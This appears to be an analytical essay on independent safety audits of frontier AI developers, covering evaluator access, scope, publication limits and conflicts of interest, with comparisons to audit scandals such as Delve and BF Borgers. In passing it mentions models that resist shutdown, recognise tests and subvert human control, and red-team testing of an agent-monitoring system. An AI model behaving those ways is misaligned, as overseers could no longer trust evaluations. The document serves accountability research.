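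The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means, and Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the three standards it names. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so an assessor with AL3 access could understand a model thoroughly and still not know whether managers ignored a warning about it.

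More access mainly raises the chance of finding a breach. It can also reduce false alarms, because an assessor with more time and context can repeat a test that gave a surprising result before reporting it. But assessors often have little time. For example, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

Auditors cannot answer some questions without the developer's records. A model that behaves perfectly in a test of whether it resists being shut down may be safe, or the developer may have trained it to do well on that test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argues that only access to training data and logs can settle this, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. The problem is worse when models recognise when they are being tested, which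 Apollo Research (2026) gives as a reason for assessors to examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will have access to relevant code and datasets, and to records of reinforcement learning that include the model's reasoning and rewards. Apollo can also query checkpoints from the middle of training. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable, but Apollo would usually have to see the withheld material to know whether OpenAI had kept it.

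### Which question it answers

An assessor's findings can be honest but of little use if the assessment covers an unimportant question. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models and also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one training run, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. METR's review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was also narrow. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the review considered whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR stated that its summary did not assess whether the model follows its intended goals. A hurried reader may miss these limits and remember only that METR reviewed the model.

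According to Mowshowitz, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors test the models and some of OpenAI's tools for evaluating them, but nobody checks whether OpenAI withdraws models that fail. Transluce's planned follow-on assessment would come closer, since OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect release decisions.

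A narrow scope can also help assessors find more breaches. Six people who look at everything might find 10% of all breaches. If they concentrate on a fifth of the company's work and find 80% of the breaches there, they find 16% of the total, provided the breaches are evenly spread. Assessors with few staff should probably specialise. Letting the developer choose which fifth they examine is risky, because the developer has the best idea of where the breaches are and the most to lose if somebody finds them.

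### Whom it may speak to

Employees can tell an assessor which records to ask for and which official procedures everyone ignores. At OpenAI, Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with staff whom the company has approved in advance, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Infobae adds that formal conversations must be on record. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team.

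An employee therefore couldn't tell the assessor bad news without her employer knowing. Many employees would keep quiet, and the assessor would never learn where to look. Von Arx says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. The ostensible reason, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, was that they had improperly shared information while collaborating with outsiders on safety. Mowshowitz leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but warns that they may deter other staff from helping assessors. A company must be able to act against leaks, but colleagues who cannot see the evidence have trouble telling a justified dismissal from retaliation, so either may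 deter them about equally.

All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and say the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access. When Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given Altman's public promise, nobody had a good answer. As former employees, the three may bear a grudge, but they have seen from the inside how OpenAI works with assessors, which few other critics have.

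### What it may publish

Restrictions on publishing affect the last term of the formula, the chance that an assessor reports a breach it has found. They also mean that the developer may read every finding and fix the problems, while the public reads only a summary the developer has approved.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the results (METR, 2026). Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities and gave the company a 61-page report. OpenAI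 says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the assessors have not verified this. The exercise probably made OpenAI safer, but outsiders learned rather little from it. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the assessors were not free to disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text.

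Apollo negotiated better terms for its two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction weakens its conclusions.

The rule about conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's evaluators that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the evaluators find logs that prove it, they can publish the finding, subject to redaction. Otherwise they have to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but presumably can't repeat what the engineer said. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because an engineer can be mistaken and gossip is poor evidence. But the rule gives the company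 a say over evidence that its own staff are best placed to provide.

### Whether it may return

An assessor that hopes to be invited back may accept a narrow scope as well as soften its report. OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on their second assessment. Transluce expects about eight more weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and more detail on OpenAI's tests. METR and Transluce could therefore lose this further work while they are still writing up the first round.

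There is no public sign that either has held anything back. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, yet in November it published a report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development, which alarmed people in the field. Well-known assessors have some protection because a developer that shut out a respected critic would attract suspicion, but it could drop a smaller group from the next round without anyone noticing.

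### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Less than three weeks after the agreements, Apollo complained publicly. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI took the whole assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reported. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company intended to give. He said he was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while talks continued.

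According to Infobae, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, Chen also said in his reply that the assessors had access to the company's largest training run to date, including its transcripts and monitoring systems, and to staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He confirmed that it was a reinforcement learning run, the largest OpenAI had ever done by computing power.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because a single run can be the largest in the company's history and still be one part of one model's training. Whether one run is enough depends on what Apollo set out to test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four claims: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened when OpenAI used its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning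 behind it. One training run could provide a lot of evidence on the first claim, but it could hardly settle the third, which is about what models did after training.

Nightingale similarly argued in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Nightingale expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Nightingale's founder is Sydney Von Arx, who criticised the programme in November, so the memo adds detail to her earlier criticism but is not independent of it. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, responded that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

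Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much Apollo asked for and did not get. Chen's phrase "initial access" does not rule out more access later, and the talks were still going on in early December.

### Good reasons for limits

A developer can have legitimate reasons to refuse an assessor access. An assessor that can retrain a model or examine its safeguards learns how to defeat those safeguards, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design. An assessor that works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and some of it would be valuable to rivals.

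Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, often from people who are busy preparing a release. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that assessors have secrets too. If a developer learns the questions in a private test, it can train the model on them, which makes the test worthless.

Other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, escorts, rooms where inspectors can read documents but not copy them, and logs of everything inspectors open. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably deal with most of the danger. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards for remote assessors who need to study a model's internals. OpenAI's escorts and company laptops are therefore ordinary precautions, and they limit what an assessor can carry away much more than what she can find. A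 ban on reading Slack is harder to justify as a precaution, since OpenAI already trusts the same people with source code and unreleased models. Slack does contain private messages about colleagues, but OpenAI could exclude personal channels and open the ones about training and safety.

Apollo Research suggests that an assessor could review sensitive material in full and publish only its conclusion. This protects secrets without limiting what the assessor can examine. However, readers cannot check the conclusion against the evidence, so they must trust the assessor completely, and a captured assessor could use the arrangement to hide a biased review.

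### Meta-transparency

Apollo insisted above all on "meta-transparency", its term for the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its own work, whatever OpenAI redacts. This is progress, because METR and Redwood had no such freedom over redactions in their summer exercise.

Meta-transparency makes a clean report easier to interpret because readers can tell how much access the assessor had. Suppose 20% of a developer's safety claims are false. An assessor with good access finds and reports 80% of the false claims, one with poor access finds and reports 10%, and neither raises false alarms. If the first assessor passes a claim, the chance that it is false drops to about 5%. If the second passes it, the chance is still 18%, barely lower than before the assessment. Without meta-transparency, the two reports might look the same, but even with it, the assessor with poor access still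 misses 90% of the false claims.

Disclosure might also push developers to grant more access, if readers treat a refusal as a bad sign. How bad depends on how often honest developers refuse. Suppose again that one claim in five is false, and that developers refuse access in 60% of those cases. If honest developers refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the chance that the claim is false from 20% to 75%. If they refuse half the time, for reasons of security or trade secrecy, it raises the chance only to 23%. Broad grounds for withholding, like those in Apollo's agreement, let a developer with something to hide give the same reasons for refusing as an honest one.

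An assessor can disclose only the limits it knows about. Apollo can report that OpenAI redacted a page or declined an attestation, but it can't report that it lacked a relevant set of logs if nobody told it the logs existed. It also needs the courage to exercise its right to disclose against a company it hopes to work with again. Meinke did speak up, and the public learned of the problem months before any final report. Chen replied that Apollo had tried to influence a decision still under discussion. A published list of what Apollo requested, what OpenAI refused and on which grounds would let outsiders judge the dispute, and most of it could probably be published without revealing secrets.

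## Ties of staff, investors and donors

Apollo negotiated hard over what its evaluators could see and publish at OpenAI, but such terms do little to address conflicts of interest. An evaluator with excellent access may still own shares in the developer, have close friends there or hope to work there, and the donors who pay her salary may also have invested in it.

### Past and future jobs

Frontier developers hire for much the same skills as assessors do, and they pay far more than non-profits. An evaluator who is being considered for a job at a developer has a reason to play down a gap she finds in its monitoring, just as an assessor does when it hopes for a follow-on contract.

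*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left a rating agency for a company they had rated. It compared each analyst's ratings of that company with another agency's over time. Before changing jobs, the analysts became more generous than the other agency, whereas an improvement in the company's finances should have raised both ratings. The analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so they were probably not just optimists.

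Menon and Williams found in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004) that companies that employed a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported larger abnormal accruals, meaning adjustments to profit that the business does not readily explain. This could be because companies that manipulate their profits are keener to hire their auditors' former colleagues. Geiger, North and O'Connell found little sign of worse accounts at companies that hired financial executives straight from their auditor in *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (2005).

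Job prospects can also improve an assessor's work. In *The Job Rating Game* (2020), Kempf found that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate credit analysts, which gives analysts a reason to be accurate. They also have a reason to be lenient towards a company they are assessing if it might hire them. Both incentives fit the finding that departing analysts favoured only their future employer. Bond analysts can usually look for jobs at companies they don't assess, but AI evaluators have perhaps half a dozen frontier developers as potential employers and may have assessed most of them.

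Showing that a job offer changed a finding would require a second assessor's view of the same evidence, as in the credit study. Since the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, when an analyst joins a company she recently helped to rate, American rating agencies have had to review whether the conflict of interest influenced her rating. AI assessors have no such duty, and a second assessor seldom reviews confidential evidence.

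The effect of a past job is harder to predict. A former employee knows where the developer's problems are, which helps her find breaches, but she may feel loyal to old colleagues or resent them. Many of METR's staff used to work for AI developers. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names its founder, Beth Barnes, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and two more recent recruits, Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from DeepMind.

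### Shares and shared investors

People who leave a developer often keep shares in it, and Koivula and Tlaie warn that equity an assessor cannot yet sell could bias her judgement. As an invented example, suppose she holds $2 million in shares and her finding lowers the company's value by 2%. She loses $40,000. If the developer might also offer her a job that pays an extra $300,000 a year for three years, and a harsh finding would cut her chance of getting it by ten percentage points, she loses another $90,000 on average. Most findings will not change a company's value at all, so the job is probably the greater temptation for most evaluators. The shares matter more when the company is about to go public.

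Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects to this arrangement but acknowledges, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Anthropic and Goodfire also share investors. Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's April 2025 funding round and Lightspeed took part, and both venture capital firms have large investments in Anthropic.

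Investors in Anthropic would gain if Goodfire were too harsh on OpenAI. Comparing how severely Goodfire judges the same behaviour in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would test for this bias. But Goodfire mostly helps OpenAI's own researchers, so a leak of technical knowledge to a rival seems a bigger danger than an unfair verdict. Outsiders would have little chance of detecting such a leak.

### Donors with money in AI

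METR refuses developers' fees and says it also cannot accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. Its founder had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, provided that the donors were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR still accepts free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for research, engineering and evaluations.

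METR's donors matter more now that it has announced $71 million in commitments, in August 2026. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. It also receives grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Having this many funders limits the influence of any one of them. But Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also invested. Either may have since sold or given away shares.

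The tie that drew the most attention concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through two charities, the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check Bass's claim. Forbes had estimated that Moskovitz and his wife had donated up to 0.8% of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth more than $7 billion.

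Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR's published list of supporters names neither charity, but the list is not exhaustive, so the last link in Bass's chain, from the charities to METR, is unproven.

Moskovitz's reply deals with his own gain, but a foundation that holds shares can give away more when they rise. If the stake is worth $7 billion, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the foundation $70 million, about what METR raised in half a year. A donor could influence an assessor without asking for anything, because the assessor can guess what would please him. Evidence of such influence might be a pattern of milder findings about developers in which donors hold shares, or a grant that ended after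 a harsh report, but nobody has produced either for METR.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the complaint to the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support assessors, and staff move among the companies, charities and assessors. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. Most would be suspicious, and he is right that public trust depends on appearances as well as conduct. But these ties don't show in which direction they might bias an assessment. Many of these donors give money because they fear AI, and they may prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones.

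### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 the non-profit Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch disclosed in a revision of its paper that OpenAI had supported the work on FrontierMath.

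In January 2025, a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on them, and was preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not see.

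There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. Epoch later measured about 10% for the public release of o3, but that was a different version, tested under different conditions. Comparing o3's scores on the problems OpenAI had seen with its scores on those it had not would provide better evidence. Even if the original score was fair, by staying silent, Epoch deprived readers of a reason to treat it with caution and the mathematicians of a chance to decline the work.

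Epoch AI now publishes its larger donations. Its *Support us* page lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Moskovitz and his wife have long been Coefficient Giving's main funders, so for anyone worried about his Anthropic shares, Epoch is a better-documented case than METR.

### A shared outlook

An assessor with no financial interest in a developer can still come to share its views. James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), where he tried to explain why American regulators had been so lenient with banks. He suggested that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of high status, and people they know socially.

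All three influences are plausible in AI. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also disclosed that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who thinks METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic, points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

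Friendship probably affects audits. Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do School Ties between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?*, examined Chinese listed companies whose auditors had attended the same university as their executives. These auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, and the companies were more likely to have to revise their profits downwards later. The revisions suggest that the favourable opinions were not simply the result of auditors having better information.

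With AI, a shared outlook may affect which questions evaluators ask more than how they answer them. Evaluators and developers who both worry about models escaping human control will study that risk closely and may neglect others. A developer can also take advantage of an outlook through its choice of reviewers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and a company that can choose will presumably prefer people who already broadly sympathise with it. To detect the bias, one could remove the developer's name from some findings and ask outsiders from other fields to grade their severity. Consistently harsher grades from the outsiders would be a warning, though they might also have misunderstood the evidence.

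### What AEF-1 asks

The AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1, a document of about 19 pages that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, whom NPR interviewed, chairs the forum. Bak-Coleman examined the document's clauses on independence.

| Clause | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The assessed company must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially | Control by a rival of the assessed company |
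| 2.4 | The evaluator must clearly disclose relevant potential conflicts of interest | Ties that the evaluator considers irrelevant |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator must disclose a competitor's equity stake | The stake may remain after disclosure |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator must say whether staff on the evaluation simultaneously work for the assessed company or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

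Bak-Coleman also says the standard is too lenient about ties of family and friendship, ignores the hope of future access, and lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, an evaluator gives his shares to his sister and negotiates a job at four times his salary with the company he is assessing, and no specific question on the checklist covers either. The general duty in clause 2.4 seems to cover a job offer. But a checklist is useful mainly because people overlook their own conflicts, and this one covers only current employment. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

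The most serious of Bak-Coleman's real examples concerns METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was literally correct. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the talks comes from METR's own disclosures in the report, so METR was open about the conflict of interest but did not remove it.

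METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a stricter test than the checklist. Under the policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, staff must write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. Many would if the conflict were a job negotiation. However, METR applies the test to itself, and people tend to judge leniently how their own conflicts look.

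The examples of past work for OpenAI are weaker. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his old job, though METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had announced where he came from. Wired reported that he had left OpenAI partly because he thought its economic research was turning into advocacy, so he might be as likely to judge the company harshly as kindly. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce study that tested the same model. Both ties could be found, but readers of an assessment should not have to search its authors' websites for them.

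People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's November post by pointing him to AEF-1, which prompted his December criticism. Neither the Forum nor METR appears to have answered that criticism publicly.

METR's published findings are some evidence of its independence. In May 2026 it concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence (METR, 2026). The November assessment, made while the evaluator was discussing a job, found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is less clearly a finding against the company, because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models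 about twice as fast as a year before, which would worry a regulator but might well please a prospective shareholder. The May review is better evidence of independence, because it is hard to see who at Anthropic would have wanted its findings.

### Rules for a small pool of experts

The usual defence of these ties is that very few people can assess a frontier developer, and most of them learned to do so at one. Suppose an expert with ties to the developer finds 80 of 100 breaches and reports 68 of them, while a newcomer without ties finds 50 and reports them all. The expert is still more useful, and would remain so unless she hid more than three-eighths of her findings. A rule that excluded everyone with a tie could therefore make assessments worse.

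The argument is weaker than it looks, because an assessment team can divide the work. The expert with ties can look for breaches while a colleague without ties decides what to report. The public could then learn of all 80 breaches if the expert passes on everything she finds, or 72 if she withholds a tenth. American heart associations use a similar rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a panellist with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

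Assessors like disclosure because it excludes nobody, but it leaves readers to work out how much to discount a finding. It can also make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid advisers more when other people overestimated the value of coins in a jar. The advisers suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once people had been warned. Professional assessors, unlike laboratory volunteers, have reputations to protect, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

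Recusal is a better way to handle job talks. American auditors who discuss a job with a client must tell their firm, which takes them off the audit. A six-person AI team that did the same would lose one member for a while but could keep the rest of its expertise. Recusal does not work for an evaluator who hopes for an offer but hasn't yet spoken to anyone.

A cooling-off period deals with that hope by delaying the reward. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an accounting firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A one-year ban on joining an assessed developer would be harder on AI evaluators than on accountants, because evaluators' skills date quickly and few other employers want them. Assessors could limit the ban to the people who decide what a report concludes. They have less reason to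 delay recruits from developers, whose knowledge is most useful when fresh, as long as those recruits do not judge their own past work.

The obvious remedy for staff who own shares in a developer is to sell them, though former employees of a private company may be unable to. They will have less excuse for keeping the shares once these trade on a stock exchange. A rule for staff would not cover donors, and an assessor that refused money from every foundation invested in AI might lose much of its budget. It could at least ask large donors how much they have invested in the developers it assesses, and publish the answers with its findings.

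## Fabricated, empty and deceived assessments

Rules about shares and job offers are little help if nobody carried out the assessment, or if it tested nothing important. A laboratory that tests kettles can certify one without switching it on. It can carefully inspect every kettle's colour and finish but ignore the wiring. Or it can test properly and still be fooled, because the manufacturer sent it a specially built kettle and sells a cheaper one in the shops.

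A laboratory that invents a test result saves the cost of the work, so it can undercut honest rivals on price and speed. An empty test may contain no false statements, and it suits both the laboratory and the manufacturer. Only the manufacturer gains from submitting a special kettle for testing. Buying a kettle in a shop and repeating the test would expose the invented result and the special sample, but not the empty test, because a second laboratory that followed the same instructions would get the same result.

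### The allegations against Delve

Before a large company lets a software supplier handle its data, it often asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. An accounting firm uses criteria from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, to examine how the supplier protects its information systems. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the criteria as a framework for licensed, independent accountants. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the supplier's safeguards are well designed. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period of months. The supplier describes its own safeguards, but the auditor must design the tests, carry them out and write the conclusions.

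Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 and valued by Inc. at $300 million, sells software that prepares companies for these audits. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous critic who claims to work for one of Delve's customers, accused the start-up of faking audits. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the start-up wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, before any auditor had seen evidence, and that audit firms then signed them.

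The main evidence is a set of draft reports that anyone could open through a leaked spreadsheet. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them and found the same sentence about security software in 493. This is the best-known figure in the affair but not the most damaging, because the sentence appears where clients describe their own safeguards and could simply show that they used one template.

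The auditors' conclusions are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test certain safeguards because no client had suffered a security incident, made a significant change to its key staff or lost a customer. Every report left the same word out of the conclusion about incidents, and gave a conclusion about incidents under the heading of cyber insurance. One client, Duos Edge, had replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own, but its report contained the same tests and conclusions as the others.

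Some drafts contained the test results and a final verdict before the client had supplied a description of its business. DeepDelver reports that Delve told one customer a draft was only a starting point. But when DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final versions on clients' websites, the only difference was the audit firm's digital signature.

DeepDelver says two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months, and calls them certification mills that operate from India behind American addresses. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the business blog Development Corporate.

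Delve denies the allegations. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve's founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" in a video on 3 April. According to Inc., Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. But its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, conceded that "we grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. He offered every customer a free repeat audit and promised a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

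The files may well be stolen, but they could still be genuine. Templates explain the identical descriptions much better than they explain why an auditor of hundreds of companies never came across one that had lost a customer. But DeepDelver is anonymous and hard to question, and may have unknown motives. No court or professional body appears to have ruled publicly on the case, so the allegations remain unproven, though DeepDelver has published the files for others to check.

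If the allegations are true, some of Delve's customers were also at fault. DeepDelver admits that the author's own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long. The company had bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 and wanted the job done quickly. Such a report most misleads the audited company's own customers, who had no part in choosing the auditor. Even so, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the liability.

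In May 2026 the AICPA alerted its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms' work, to SOC 2 audits with identical reports, sample sizes and tests, though it did not name Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that looking at one file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare about five audits led by different partners. Firms that fail may have to revise their procedures or let outsiders review their completed work.

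The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). Better criteria make empty audits less likely, but they don't help when an auditor never looks at the evidence. This limit matters for AI because the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification for AI systems and agents in October 2026 (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

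### BF Borgers

A regulator has concluded a comparable case in the auditing of listed companies. In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner with failing to follow auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The SEC also alleged that the firm had fabricated documents to make it look as though it had followed the standards. According to Cooley PubCo (2024), the firm's audit reports in more than 500 of the filings falsely stated that the work met the standards. The commission's order describes staff copying working papers from earlier audits, changing the dates, and recording planning meetings that never took place.

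The SEC called BF Borgers a "sham audit mill", according to The Trusted Professional's *Citing 'Massive Fraud' Affecting More Than 1,500 Filings, SEC Suspends and Fines*. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted permanent suspension from SEC work. They settled without admitting or denying the findings (King & Spalding, *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million*, 2024), so no court tested the evidence. The case against BF Borgers is still much firmer than the one against Delve, because the SEC can demand documents and it examined the firm's files.

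The volume of work alone was suspicious. Over 30 months, 1,500 filings come to 50 a month, or more than two every working day. Global Relay's *SEC charges auditor BF Borgers with ‘massive fraud’* notes that Benjamin Borgers was the firm's only audit partner. Many of the filings needed only a quarterly review, which is lighter than an audit, but one person could hardly have supervised them all properly. The filings were public, so anyone could have counted them, but investors usually read one company's accounts at a time, and in each set the auditor's statement looked normal.

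### TRUSTe and the weak seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first presented in 2006, Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, checked whether that reassurance was justified. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that visited websites automatically and recorded which ones sent spam or offered harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Edelman advised SiteAdvisor, but that gave him no obvious reason to favour this result.

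TRUSTe's requirements mostly covered what a site disclosed in its privacy policy, so a site could meet them and still treat its visitors badly. The result was adverse selection, in which a weak test attracts the applicants that most need to hide something. A dubious site may gain much more business from a seal than a famous shop that people already trust. If the test keeps few dubious sites out, they will be over-represented among the seal's holders.

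A seal is bad news about its holder when

a(bad) × s(bad) > a(good) × s(good)

where a is the share of sites that apply and s is the share of applicants that pass. Edelman's figures imply that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal. If TRUSTe passed everyone who applied, it would have had to reject 55% of the untrustworthy applicants just to make its seal uninformative. It would have had to reject more than that to make the seal worth something.

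In Edelman's data, a stricter seal from BBBOnLine did not disproportionately attract untrustworthy sites. So a voluntary seal can attract good applicants if bad ones expect to fail. A loose certificate for AI products would probably appeal most to companies that buyers have reason to distrust.

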